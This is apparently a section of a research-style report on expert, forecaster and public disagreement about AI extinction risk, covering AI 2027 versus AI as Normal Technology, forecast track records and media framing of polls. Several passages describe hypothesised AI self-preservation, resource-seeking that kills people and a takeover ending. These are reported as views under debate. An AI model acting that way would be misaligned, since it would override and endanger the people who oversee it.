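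The two groups gave similar chances that people misusing AI would cause a large fall in human well-being by 2100, with the sceptics at 4% and the specialists at 2%. They disagreed most about AI acting for itself. The specialists gave a 12% chance that AI would intentionally cause human extinction by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.02%.

### What would a powerful AI want?

The sceptics argued that an AI could have any of an enormous range of goals, very few of which would require getting rid of people. One thought an AI might just as well pursue pure mathematics. Others said AI would absorb human values from the human data it learned from, or that violence has serious drawbacks and a clever system would usually find an easier way.

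The specialists replied that almost any goal would give an AI a reason to seek resources and control, so people could die because they threatened it or because it had other uses for the land and energy they need. The sceptics accepted that this was possible but wanted to see it happen before they called it likely.

That reply reflects a wider difference in what each side counts as evidence. The sceptics began with the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they thought long chains of theoretical reasoning had a poor record. The specialists began with the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. Both sides were drawing on real history, but which history applies depends on whether advanced AI will be more like a new technology or a new species, and the participants had no neutral way to settle that.

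Some sceptics also expected less from powerful AI. They thought that a few important tasks would still need people, as happened for years with self-driving cars, and that AI would struggle to gain physical power without much better robots. The median sceptic gave a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not use it widely, compared with 4% for the median specialist.

A low estimate of the risk didn't always mean low concern. "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk", one sceptic wrote. Another thought governments should respond to a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity in the same way as to a 25% chance.

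### Do the doubters know the arguments?

Field sorts the beliefs of the experts he surveyed into two clusters. Experts who see AI as a controllable tool tend to doubt the danger, know less about AI safety research and want AGI sooner. Those who see AI as an uncontrollable agent expect advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control, and give safety more priority.

A third of the experts had never heard of the alignment problem or knew it only by name, and 58% were equally unfamiliar with "scalable oversight", which means supervising AI on work too hard for people to check. But 43% were also this unfamiliar with empirical risk minimisation, a basic idea in machine learning theory, so some of them may know these ideas well without knowing the textbook names.

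Timing mattered more in Field's survey than it did among the 22 forecasters. He defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Of the experts, 42% agreed that AGI was "too far away to be worth worrying about". On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), academics averaged 3.18 and safety researchers 1.86. Safety researchers were also more likely to think that existing methods could produce AGI. However, the survey included only about ten safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge.

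The experts weren't always consistent. About 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so at least 19% must have agreed with this while also thinking AGI was too far away to worry about. Perhaps they wanted the work to start later, or wanted other people to do it.

The 2023 study is better than Field's survey for testing whether unfamiliarity causes the doubt, because its sceptics read the arguments and spent weeks discussing them with people who believed them. The sceptics' median estimate moved by 0.02 percentage points. Unfamiliarity may explain some of the doubt among AI researchers in general, but it explains very little of the doubt among people who have studied the question.

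### "AI 2027" and "AI as Normal Technology"

Two pieces published in April 2025 set out the rival views in full. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and three co-authors, tells the story of an imaginary AI company. Its reasoning runs roughly like this:

1. AI becomes good enough at programming to do most of the engineering in AI research.
2. The company runs a huge number of copies, and its research speeds up.
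3. The faster research produces better AI researchers, which speed it up again.
4. Within months, the company has superintelligence.
5. Rivals are close behind, so nobody takes the time to make sure that the system shares human goals.

The story has two endings. In one, the company slows down and people stay in charge. In the other, it keeps racing and the AI eventually kills everyone.

*AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, divides a new technology's path from the laboratory to widespread use into stages. A language model is a method that somebody has to turn into a product, such as an editor that helps people write code. A few individuals then start using the product to make simple apps, and much later other people and organisations change how they work to take advantage of it. Each stage takes time. Factories needed decades to benefit much from electric motors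 because they first had to rearrange their buildings and their work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread the same way, most slowly where mistakes are dangerous, which would give people time to notice problems and fix them.

The two arguments diverge at the third step of *AI 2027*. Narayanan and Kapoor can accept that AI will write nearly all of a company's code and still expect hospitals, courts and power stations to change slowly. AI Futures Project's reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, calls this the biggest disagreement. The group expects AI to start improving itself within two to ten years, and to become so capable that Narayanan and Kapoor's estimates of its limits will no longer matter.

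Slow adoption does little to answer that argument, because an AI company can use a new model in its own research the day training ends, however long hospitals take to adopt it. Slow adoption also offers little protection against misuse, since a hacker needs only a working model. For both dangers, Narayanan and Kapoor's case rests more on their other proposals, such as limiting what AI systems can access and making society more resilient.

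Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, argues that it is hard to find a middle ground between the two views or to understand one while committed to the other. Even so, the two teams agree on a good deal in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025). Both accept that AI could still be failing at routine tasks in 2029 and yet have at least as large an effect as the internet. Both also say that nobody has solved alignment, that AI should not control critical systems on its own, and that companies should be open about their work and submit to outside audits. They want governments to be able to detect a company that is secretly letting AI improve itself.

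The two teams agree that AI will be a normal technology until "strong AGI" exists, and that strong AGI would not be normal if it arrived soon. Their dispute is therefore largely about timing, unlike the 2023 dispute between sceptics and specialists.

The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, doesn't regard its story as inevitable. In July 2026 the group proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, making companies more open and spreading power among more companies and countries, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). It thinks people can't prevent superintelligence but can delay it to gain time to prepare.

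### Can AI research speed itself up?

Whether AI research can keep accelerating depends on how much each new model speeds up research and how much harder the next improvement is to find. Suppose each generation of models doubles the speed of research, and the first takes 12 months to produce. If each generation needs 1.5 times as much research as the one before, the second takes nine months, the third just under seven and the fourth about five. At that rate, any number of generations would fit into four years, though a shortage of chips or electricity would stop the process first. If each generation needs three times as much research as the one before, the second takes 18 months and the third 27, so progress slows even though AI is doing more of the work.

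Research also includes work that faster programming doesn't speed up. Suppose a project takes 60 days of programming and 40 days of waiting for experiments and deciding what to try next. If AI makes the programming ten times faster, the project takes 46 days instead of 100. Even instant programming would make the project only 2.5 times faster. *AI 2027* argues that better AI will also choose better experiments, so the 40 days will shrink too.

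The evidence from 2026 partly supports both sides. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI's help, which is consistent with the first stages of *AI 2027*. But a speed-up that stayed at two times would fit ten years of progress into five, which is not an explosion. Those ten years of progress would take nearly eight years at the low end of METR's plausible range (1.3 times) and a little over three at the high end (3 times). OpenAI's own measurements showed only a small increase.

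The evidence on judgment favours Narayanan and Kapoor. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested could do the engineering but could not produce results that the original authors accepted, and OpenAI's research agents often needed human help. Neither finding shows whether AI is improving at the parts of research that faster programming does not speed up.

The two views differ over whether the speed-up will keep growing, so a single estimate can't settle the dispute. If METR repeated its measurement in a year and still found a factor of about two, the self-improvement loop would look weak. A factor of four or five would be much harder for Narayanan and Kapoor to explain.

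## Whose forecasts have held up better?

People who doubt AI danger point out that the best-known predictions of human-level AI from the 1960s were far too early, while worried people cite forecasts of AI's test scores in the early 2020s, most of which underestimated how quickly the scores would rise. Neither record is much evidence of how accurate forecasts of catastrophe are, because nobody can yet score those forecasts.

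### The failures that doubters cite

In 1965 Herbert Simon, who later won a Nobel Prize in economics, wrote that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. By 1985 they could not. Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating AI would be largely solved within a generation. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted him as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years, though he said the magazine had misquoted him.

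People still quote these predictions partly because they were so wrong, so they are a poor guide to what the field believed. In Donald Michie's 1972 poll of computer scientists, almost none expected human-level machines within ten years.

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, used a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Of those 95, 34 put it 16 to 25 years ahead, which fits the old joke that AI is always twenty years away. A cynical explanation is that a twenty-year forecast makes a researcher's work seem important, but nobody can check it until the researcher has retired.

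If predictors had been closing in on a real date, the predicted wait should have shortened over the decades. But nearly two-thirds of the predictions fell outside the 16-to-25-year range, and only 15 of the 95 had failed by 2012, because the rest named later years. Someone who said "twenty years" in 2010 may still be right. The study also treated each survey as a single prediction, so a poll of 67 scientists counted the same as one magazine interview.

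One of the study's best-known findings, that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's, was a mistake. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that Armstrong and Sotala misread a spreadsheet column. They thought it showed who was an expert, but it recorded how people had reached their predictions, so Ray Kurzweil and several others appeared in both groups. Armstrong then sorted the predictions by profession. Among people working on AGI, 54% of predictions fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% among other AI researchers. The people trying to build AGI were the most likely to say it was fairly close, either because they knew more or because optimists choose that work.

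#### Do people predict AI just within their own lifetimes?

Another theory is that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from death. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the predictor's life expectancy for 55 predictions. Only 12, or 22%, gave a date within five years of the predictor's expected death. If the dates had been spread evenly over the thirty years before and after the expected death, about 17% would have fallen in that range by chance, so the data give the theory little support.

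The test also counts against the opposite theory, that doubters predict AI will arrive just after their own deaths so that they needn't think about it. Those dates would have fallen in the same ten-year window. But everyone in the database had published a prediction, so the result may not apply to the public.

### Forecasts that were too slow

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 persuasion tournament had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probability each group had assigned to the AI progress that occurred.

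| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, multiple-choice questions at school to postgraduate level | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |

One surprise wouldn't prove much, since a good forecaster who gives many events a 2.3% chance should see about one in 43 of them happen. Four surprises are harder to excuse, though they are weaker evidence than four independent ones would be, because rapid progress in language models led to all four.

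Superforecasters tend to expect slow change, which helped them forecast green technology in the same tournament. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the experts expected $3.50. It cost $7.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air, but the superforecasters were closer. Expecting slow change may be sensible for most technologies but may have made forecasts about AI worse.

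Individual forecasters in the tournament could not beat two very simple methods, assuming that nothing would change and extending the current trend. Combining everyone's forecasts helped a lot, but even the combined forecasts did not clearly beat the trend line. (Many questions asked about rare events or slow-moving quantities, which suit simple methods.)

#### The MATH contest

Forecasters had already underestimated AI progress on the MATH benchmark once. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley whose group created the benchmark, paid professional forecasters to predict AI's best score over the next four years. The best score at the time was 6.9%. Steinhardt (2022) reports in *AI forecasting one year in* that the forecasters predicted 12.7% for June 2022, and AI reached 50.3%.

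Google published that result on the day of the deadline, so a day's delay would have made the forecasters look much better. It would not have helped the longer-range forecasts. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record, to predict the score for 2026. The group gave only about a one-in-four chance that the score would be above 50.3% by then, and AI reached 50.3% four years early.

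One result of the contest favours the doubters. On a test of robustness, which used images altered to fool the system, AI improved somewhat more slowly than the forecasters expected, although they had underestimated how fast it would gain abilities.

Steinhardt did better a year later, after studying what had gone wrong. AI's June 2023 score on MATH was close to the middle of the range he had predicted. In *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023), he ranks himself about level with the forecasting website Metaculus, ahead of the tournament's AI experts and further ahead of its superforecasters. The ranking is his own and covers only two questions, but he had published his forecasts and reasoning in advance.

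#### More recent forecasts

Forecasters seem to have learned from these misses. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares a survey's median forecasts with that year's best results.

| Test | Score when forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
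| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |

Two forecasts were almost exactly right, two were too slow and one was too fast. The largest error was on hacking, the skill on this list most closely tied to danger.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panel to forecast the length of the longest software tasks that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026. When the survey opened on 20 April, the record was 1.5 hours. The institute reports that the median expert predicted 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR estimated the figure for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

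Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of December would mean doubling about every seven months, METR's estimate of the pace between 2019 and 2025. The experts had in effect forecast that the old trend would continue. Nearly reaching the forecast level in May doesn't show how far off the forecast will be in December, because a single strong model can jump ahead of a trend that later models fall back towards.

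### A doubter who keeps score

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, has kept one of the most careful public records on the doubters' side. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robots, AI and space travel, and promised to review them every year until 2050, when he will be 95. He marked some "not in my lifetime", meaning not before 2050.

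In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) judged that his predictions had held up pretty well but were a little too optimistic. For example, he had said electric cars would not make up 30% of American car sales before 2027, a prediction many people thought gloomy. In 2025 the share was below 8.5%. He had also said driverless taxis would not operate in 50 of America's 100 biggest cities before 2028. The leading service, Waymo, was in five major cities in 2025 and planned to be in ten by the end of 2026.

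Most of Brooks's predictions are that something will happen "no earlier than" a certain year. Such a prediction can fail only if progress is faster than he expected, and it succeeds even if the thing never happens. In 2018 he said that there would be no permanent colony on Mars before 2036. He now calls his Mars dates wildly optimistic, but he still expects to mark them as "not wrong". His record is therefore good evidence that he wasn't too pessimistic about these technologies, but it doesn't show that he knew when they would arrive.

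Brooks also judges the borderline cases himself. He predicted that a "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027. He counts large language models as a success for this prediction, though he says he was lucky with the date and had no idea what the big thing would be. But language models are a form of deep learning, so a stricter judge might not count the prediction as correct.

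Nobody seems to have graded Brooks's whole list of predictions independently, though the Los Angeles Times columnist Michael Hiltzik praised him for deflating hype in *A leading technologist deflates hype over robots* (Hiltzik, 2026). In August, Brooks ruled on seven predictions before their dates had arrived because he considered the outcomes already clear. *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026) lists the 19 that remain open. He marked five of them "not in my lifetime", including a robot that understands its own existence, or that of people, as a six-year-old understands people.

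Brooks has mostly been right about how slowly machines enter homes, streets and orbit. His record, like Moravec's paradox, is more reassuring about robots than about people misusing software.

### How "AI 2027" is doing

*AI 2027* made precise claims about 2025, and AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares them with what happened. The group found that AI had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace on measures that could be expressed as numbers. (It published that figure early in 2026 and revised the grading in July.)

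The scenario's accuracy varied considerably by measure. Its forecast for mid-2025 had AI's score on SWE-bench Verified rising from 72% to 85%, but the best score was 74.5%, so the actual gain was about a fifth of the predicted one. The forecast for the leading company's yearly revenue was $18 billion, and OpenAI's reached about $20 billion. OpenAI reached a value of $500 billion in October, four months later than predicted.

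The average depends on how the group combines the measures. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, where progress was mostly on schedule. Counting every prediction equally raises the average to 75%, but the group preferred to average by category so that computing power would not dominate. The group had also drawn one of its original graphs incorrectly. Time horizons progressed at 66% of the pace shown on that graph, but at 104% of the pace in the model behind it.

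AI was also speeding up research less than predicted. In a comment on Second Thoughts, a newsletter that had assessed the scenario, one of the scenario's authors said this was mostly because the group now thinks it overestimated how much AI was helping at the start of 2025, not because progress had been slow since.

Outsiders have checked parts of the AI 2027 scenario. *Checking in on AI-2027* examined its forecast that AI would score 65% on OSWorld, a test of operating a computer, by August 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 62% on 29 September, and a system built on GPT-5 scored 70% a few days later. Both used a revised version of the test, which the reviewer thought was about as hard as the original.

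*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) graded a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. Of the scenario's 35 predictions for 2022 to 2024, 19 were completely right, nine were partly right or ambiguous and seven were wrong. He did worse the further ahead he looked. Seven of nine predictions were completely right for 2022, five of ten for 2023 and seven of 16 for 2024. That is still an impressive record for someone writing before ChatGPT existed.

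At 65% of the predicted pace, the jump to superintelligence that *AI 2027* placed in 2027 would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. The group expects growth in computing power and staff to slow, which pushes the dates back to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Even at a fifth of the predicted pace, the scenario, which starts in April 2025, would end in about 2038, well within most people's lifetimes.

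But that calculation assumes that the later steps will happen. Critics most dispute the claim that AI will speed up its own development so much that superintelligence follows within months. The predictions for 2025 cover events before that speed-up, so getting them roughly right doesn't show that the rest will follow.

### The public

Americans surveyed in 2018 collectively gave a 50% chance that machines would do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human by 2026. Machines are nowhere near that level in physical work. But a 50% forecast isn't wrong just because the event doesn't happen, and the median respondent predicted a 54% chance by 2028, which is still two years away.

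Technical education made little difference to the near-term answers. In GovAI's figures, respondents with a computer science or engineering degree gave a median forecast of 50% for 2028. They were clearly more cautious only on the longest range, with 73% by 2068 compared with 88% for all respondents.

The 2023 survey by Anthis and colleagues did worse, with a median forecast of AGI in 2025. GPT-5, which OpenAI released that year, scored 57% on the scale in *A Definition of AGI*, and few specialists thought AGI had arrived. The survey's median excluded people who said AGI would never come, so the public as a whole was less wrong than the median. It is too early to judge the survey's date for superintelligence, 2028.

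AI researchers may have made the opposite error by forecasting too late a date. In 2016 they predicted high-level machine intelligence in 2061, and by 2024 they had moved the date to 2042. If the newer forecast is right, the older one was 19 years too late, but neither date has arrived.

The public sometimes predicts later dates than experts and superforecasters do. In LEAP's survey, the public's median forecast for AI completing eight-hour software tasks was 2037, compared with 2030 for experts and 2028 for superforecasters. The panel also forecast when AI would beat superforecasters at forecasting. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* gives medians of 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public. AI had probably already matched superforecasters by July 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely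 reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

People outside the field have given very early dates for AGI but late ones for particular skills. Perhaps they think of AGI as a better chatbot, while eight-hour software tasks sound difficult. The surveys also polled different people in different years, so public opinion may have changed. Either way, the public has the weakest record of the three groups. In the persuasion tournament, the educated members of the public who answered the same questions scored about as well as the bottom 3% of the main participants.

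### Test scores and wider effects

Forecasts of AI's effects on the wider world have more often been too early. The machines Simon predicted, able to do all human work, still don't exist, and Waymo's taxis still need remote human help. Brooks himself was too hopeful about robots that help old people wash or get out of bed. He said in 2018 that they would not arrive before 2028, and now expects a much longer wait. According to Second Thoughts, an *AI 2027* author has acknowledged that "AI propaganda hasn't been as effective as feared".

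On the whole, this record supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI's abilities grow faster than its use. The main exception is revenue, because forecasters in the survey that Epoch AI scored expected the leading AI companies to earn about half as much in 2025 as they did.

Forecasts of dangerous AI could be wrong in either direction, depending on the danger. A hacker can use a new ability almost at once, so forecasts of misuse may predict it too late, as forecasts of test scores did. Forecasts of a takeover that depended on robots throughout the economy would be more like those that predicted change too early.

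### Does short-range accuracy carry over to the long range?

The persuasion tournament was partly designed to test whether people who were right about 2025 could be trusted about 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 questions with their estimates of the risks by 2100. So far the correlations are all close to zero, meaning that accurate forecasters were about as worried as inaccurate ones.

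The test could still have missed a real connection. Many of the questions had nothing to do with AI, and a good guess about the price of hydrogen may reveal little about how well a person judges AI. Most participants also scored so similarly that there was little difference in skill to detect.

The tournament's AI experts gave higher probabilities than its superforecasters did, both to the progress AI actually made and to extinction. This doesn't establish that the experts understand AI better, because the two groups differed in many other ways, and predicting that AI will win a mathematics medal is a different skill from predicting what it would do with power.

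Years without an AI catastrophe will do little to settle the disagreement over how likely one is. Suppose one forecaster gives a 10% chance of a catastrophe by 2050 and another gives 0.1%. The first is then giving a 90% chance that none happens, and the second 99.9%. If none happens, someone who trusted them equally at the start should favour the second by only 53% to 47%. A catastrophe would be strong evidence for the first forecaster, but if it caused human extinction, nobody would be left to compare the forecasts.

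The next useful check comes in 2030, when more of the tournament's questions will have answers. One question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. In 2022, superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

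## How is the disagreement presented in public, and does that change minds?

News coverage often presents the dispute over AI danger as a fight between two camps, and reduces a range of probabilities to one date or a flat claim. In experiments, an alarming headline or a persuasive speaker makes people more worried, at least immediately afterwards, with the largest effect on those new to the subject. But pollsters who repeated their questions during 2026 found little sign that the summer's events changed Americans' overall view of AI, even though most people had followed the news.

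### Camps, godfathers and salesmen

When OpenAI's board briefly removed Sam Altman in November 2023, The Economist explained the affair as part of a wider split between "doomers", who fear that AI could end humanity, and "boomers", who play down that fear and stress the benefits. These labels fit some people, but not Gary Marcus, who has a low opinion of today's language models and is alarmed anyway. Nor do they fit the median AI researcher in AI Impacts' 2024 survey, who gave a 10% chance of extinction or something similarly bad, which is far too high for a boomer and rather low for a doomer.

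The dispute also appears in public as a quarrel among famous scientists. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for their work on deep learning, and journalists call each of them a "godfather" of AI. Forlini's article on LeCun's "zero concerns" about extinction has the word in its headline. Hinton and Bengio, by contrast, are very worried. Comparing them with LeCun is useful because it shows that people with the deepest understanding of neural networks can still disagree about the danger. But the views of three people don't show how the rest of the field divides, and their prize was for technical work rather than for predicting how neural networks would affect society.

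Other coverage focuses on what the people giving the warnings stand to gain. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 26% of Americans in Politico's September poll thought AI leaders' warnings were marketing, meant to make their products seem more powerful or important. About half thought the leaders believed what they were saying. In Quinnipiac University's poll later that month, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Unless the two polls reached very different people, roughly a quarter of Americans or more must distrust these leaders in general but think their warnings are sincere. An article about motives may also contain no evidence on whether AI is dangerous.

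These examples show that each framing exists, but not how common it is. Researchers measure that with content analysis, sorting a sample of articles by fixed rules. Brennen, Howard and Nielsen's *An Industry-Led Debate* (2018) analysed 760 articles from six British news outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles were about companies' products, projects or announcements, and a third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. For *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Fast and Horvitz paid people to rate thirty years of New York Times coverage. The coverage was more hopeful than gloomy throughout, but worry about losing control of AI grew in the later years.

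Both studies predate ChatGPT, and neither counted how often journalists wrote about doomers, godfathers or marketing. A content analysis also can't show what readers took from an article.

### From a poll to a headline

In Public First's poll for Politico, 17% of Americans said AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% saw a moderate one. Politico combined these groups into the 63% who say AI "could" destroy humanity one day.

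Each outlet that retold the figures changed them a little more. Anadolu Agency's report, which The Express Tribune ran on 16 September, kept the word "risk" in its headline and gave the separate answers, the sample and the 2.2-point margin of error. But it rounded 63% up to "about two-thirds", which is outside that margin.

Cumhuriyet's *ABD'liler yapay zekanın günün birinde insanlığı yok edebileceğini düşünüyor*, a Turkish report with many of the same details, says that a third of respondents called the risk moderate, but only 26% did. Added to the 17% and 20% that Cumhuriyet gives correctly, the wrong figure raises the total from 63% to 70%. The report also says that 70% of Kamala Harris's voters called the risk moderate, but that figure includes everyone who called it moderate or worse.

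American outlets on the left and right made similar changes. The progressive site Common Dreams put the word "fear" in its headline. The conservative site The Blaze wrote that more than half of Americans believe AI could wipe out humanity, although it also listed the separate answers and pointed out that a belief isn't true just because it is popular. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* added a similar caution, but took the result as a reminder of how deeply Americans dislike AI. The question wasn't about liking AI, and a person can enjoy using a chatbot and still think AI carries a moderate risk of disaster.

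By 18 September the story had reached the technology site Futurism. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, reported most of the numbers correctly, but they don't support the headline. The article also understated one result by saying that 17% were almost certain that AI "could" wipe everyone out, when they had said that it almost certainly would.

People can rate a risk as moderate without being terrified of it. YouGov (2026) had recently asked about feelings directly, giving 1,099 American adults a list of feelings about advances in AI between 31 March and 2 April and letting them tick as many as they liked. 54% ticked "cautious", 47% "concerned" and 23% "scared". The "scared" share would have had to more than double in under six months for most Americans to be scared, let alone terrified. The headline's "now" also implies a change, which a single poll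 can't show.

Headlines can also understate concern. In June, Jain announced The Argument's poll with the words "25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care". Those voters had said extinction was *likely*, which is stronger than "could". They had left AI out of their top two political issues, but that is very different from not caring. Anyone who read only the headlines would think that Americans went from being indifferent to being terrified in about three months.

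The answer options in a poll also affect how the results are reported. Public First asked whether to pause the development of more advanced AI or continue it, and 48% chose a pause while 31% chose to continue. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 47% wanted companies to slow down while 30% wanted them to stop building powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety. In the same week as Politico's poll, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that Americans wanted to slow development "but not stop it". The apparent conflict with Politico's result may be mostly an effect of adding a middle option.

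### How the doomsday in "AI 2027" got delayed

*AI 2027* has a year in its title and tells its story almost month by month, which suggests much more certainty about the date than its authors had. A forecast published with the scenario estimated when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that can do the programming of an AI company's best engineer, only faster and more cheaply. Eli Lifland's median year was 2030, and he gave an 80% chance that it would arrive between 2026 and some time after 2050. Others who worked on the forecast gave medians of 2028 and 2033.

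The group later added a note to the scenario to prevent misunderstandings, explaining that 2027 was the single year they considered most likely when they published it, and that their median estimates were somewhat later.

The most likely year and the median year can differ. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, and spreads the other 45% thinly over later years and "never". Her most likely year is 2027, so she could reasonably set a story in that year. But her median year is 2029, and she thinks there is an 80% chance that AGI won't arrive in 2027.

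At the end of 2025 the AI Futures Project published a new forecasting model with later dates. The Guardian covered it in January 2026 under the headline *Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. It reported that the group now expected AI to be able to program on its own in the early 2030s instead of 2027, and superintelligence in about 2034. Although the headline described a delay in the possible destruction of humanity, the update gave no date for that, as the article noted. Humanity was destroyed in only one of the original scenario's two endings.

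Comparing 2027 with the new dates also exaggerates how much the group's forecast had changed, because 2027 was the most likely year in one forecast and the new dates were median years from another. Daniel Kokotajlo, the expert in the headline, had a median of 2028 for AGI when *AI 2027* came out. By late 2025 he was saying "around 2030", with a lot of uncertainty, so his estimate had moved back by about two years. The group complained that the Guardian and several other outlets had made substantial errors.

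*AI 2027* is partly to blame for how its forecast is received. Its title names a single year, so any change of mind looks like a failed prediction. The scenario would have found far fewer readers, though, with a range such as 2026 to 2050 in its title.

By the autumn of 2026 the group had moved its forecast earlier again, and thought that AI would probably overtake a company's best human researchers in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. Forecasters should move their dates in either direction as evidence comes in, but swings of several years within a single year are a good reason to pay more attention to the range of dates in a forecast than to the middle one.

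### When does equal space mislead?

Journalists often try to be fair by giving both sides equal space. The best-known study of how this can mislead readers is *Balance as Bias* (2004), in which Maxwell and Jules Boykoff sampled 636 articles on global warming that four leading American newspapers published between 1988 and 2002. About 53% gave roughly equal attention to the view that people were contributing to the warming and the view that natural changes could explain it. Another 35% stressed the human contribution but included the other view. Climate scientists had by then largely agreed that people were contributing, so a reader of the balanced articles would have thought the question much more open than it was.

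Boykoff and Boykoff could call this bias because they could compare newspaper coverage with climate scientists' published assessments. Nobody could test coverage of AI extinction the same way, because there is no agreed answer to compare it with. AI Impacts' 2024 survey found that AI researchers' estimates of the risk vary widely. An article that quoted only one side would hide this division, so giving both sides equal space usually informs readers on this question.

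An article that quotes both sides can still mislead readers. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study, the worried specialists put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. A reader who splits the difference with a simple average gets about 10%, while one who uses the geometric mean, the midpoint in terms of ratios, gets about 1.5%. The article gives them no reason to prefer either answer. Quoting only these two groups also leaves out everyone in the middle.

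A journalist can also invent a dispute by presenting two sides on a point where both agree. *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* agree that nobody has solved alignment and that AI companies should submit to outside audits. Presenting either point as a dispute between them would mislead readers as the climate articles did.

Quotes from opposing experts can make readers misjudge how much experts agree, even when readers also see the number on each side. In *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* (2016), Derek Koehler showed people how many members of an expert panel agreed and disagreed on various issues. Those who also read a comment from one expert on each side were worse at distinguishing issues on which the panel nearly agreed from issues on which it was split. Experts really are split on AI, but readers may still remember the two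 most extreme experts and forget that the median was 10%.

### Do stories about extinction crowd out other worries?

Some critics say talk of extinction distracts the public from harm AI is already doing, such as spreading false information or treating people unfairly. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people from the United States and Britain, showing participants news headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, about its present harms or about its benefits.

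The headlines about catastrophe made participants more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms. Whatever they had read, participants worried much more about present harms than about extinction. So the argument that talk of catastrophe distracts people from present harms looks wrong about individual readers.

Critics could reply that they were talking about institutions. Even if readers can worry about two things at once, newspapers have limited front-page space and parliaments have limited hours, and no survey of readers can show how editors and legislators divide them. Hoes and Gilardi also measured concern just after people had read the headlines, which is weak evidence of how concerned the same people would be a month later, after reading hundreds of headlines about other things.

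### Does the date matter?

Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang's 2024 experiment on AI and jobs, "Future Shock or Future Shrug?", tested three forecast dates, and only the most distant, 2060, clearly raised people's worry about losing work. If this result applies to other dangers, a report that doomsday is "delayed" may not calm readers, and might even make the forecast easier to believe.

The experiment may have been too small to detect modest effects. Its 2,440 participants were split into four groups of about 610. When two such groups answer a yes-or-no question and about half say yes, chance alone can produce a gap of five or six percentage points. A date that changed the minds of three people in a hundred would probably go undetected. Participants also read about a forecast only once, in a survey, while people outside the study see the same date repeatedly, often as part of a story about how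 things turn out.

### An evening at Harvard

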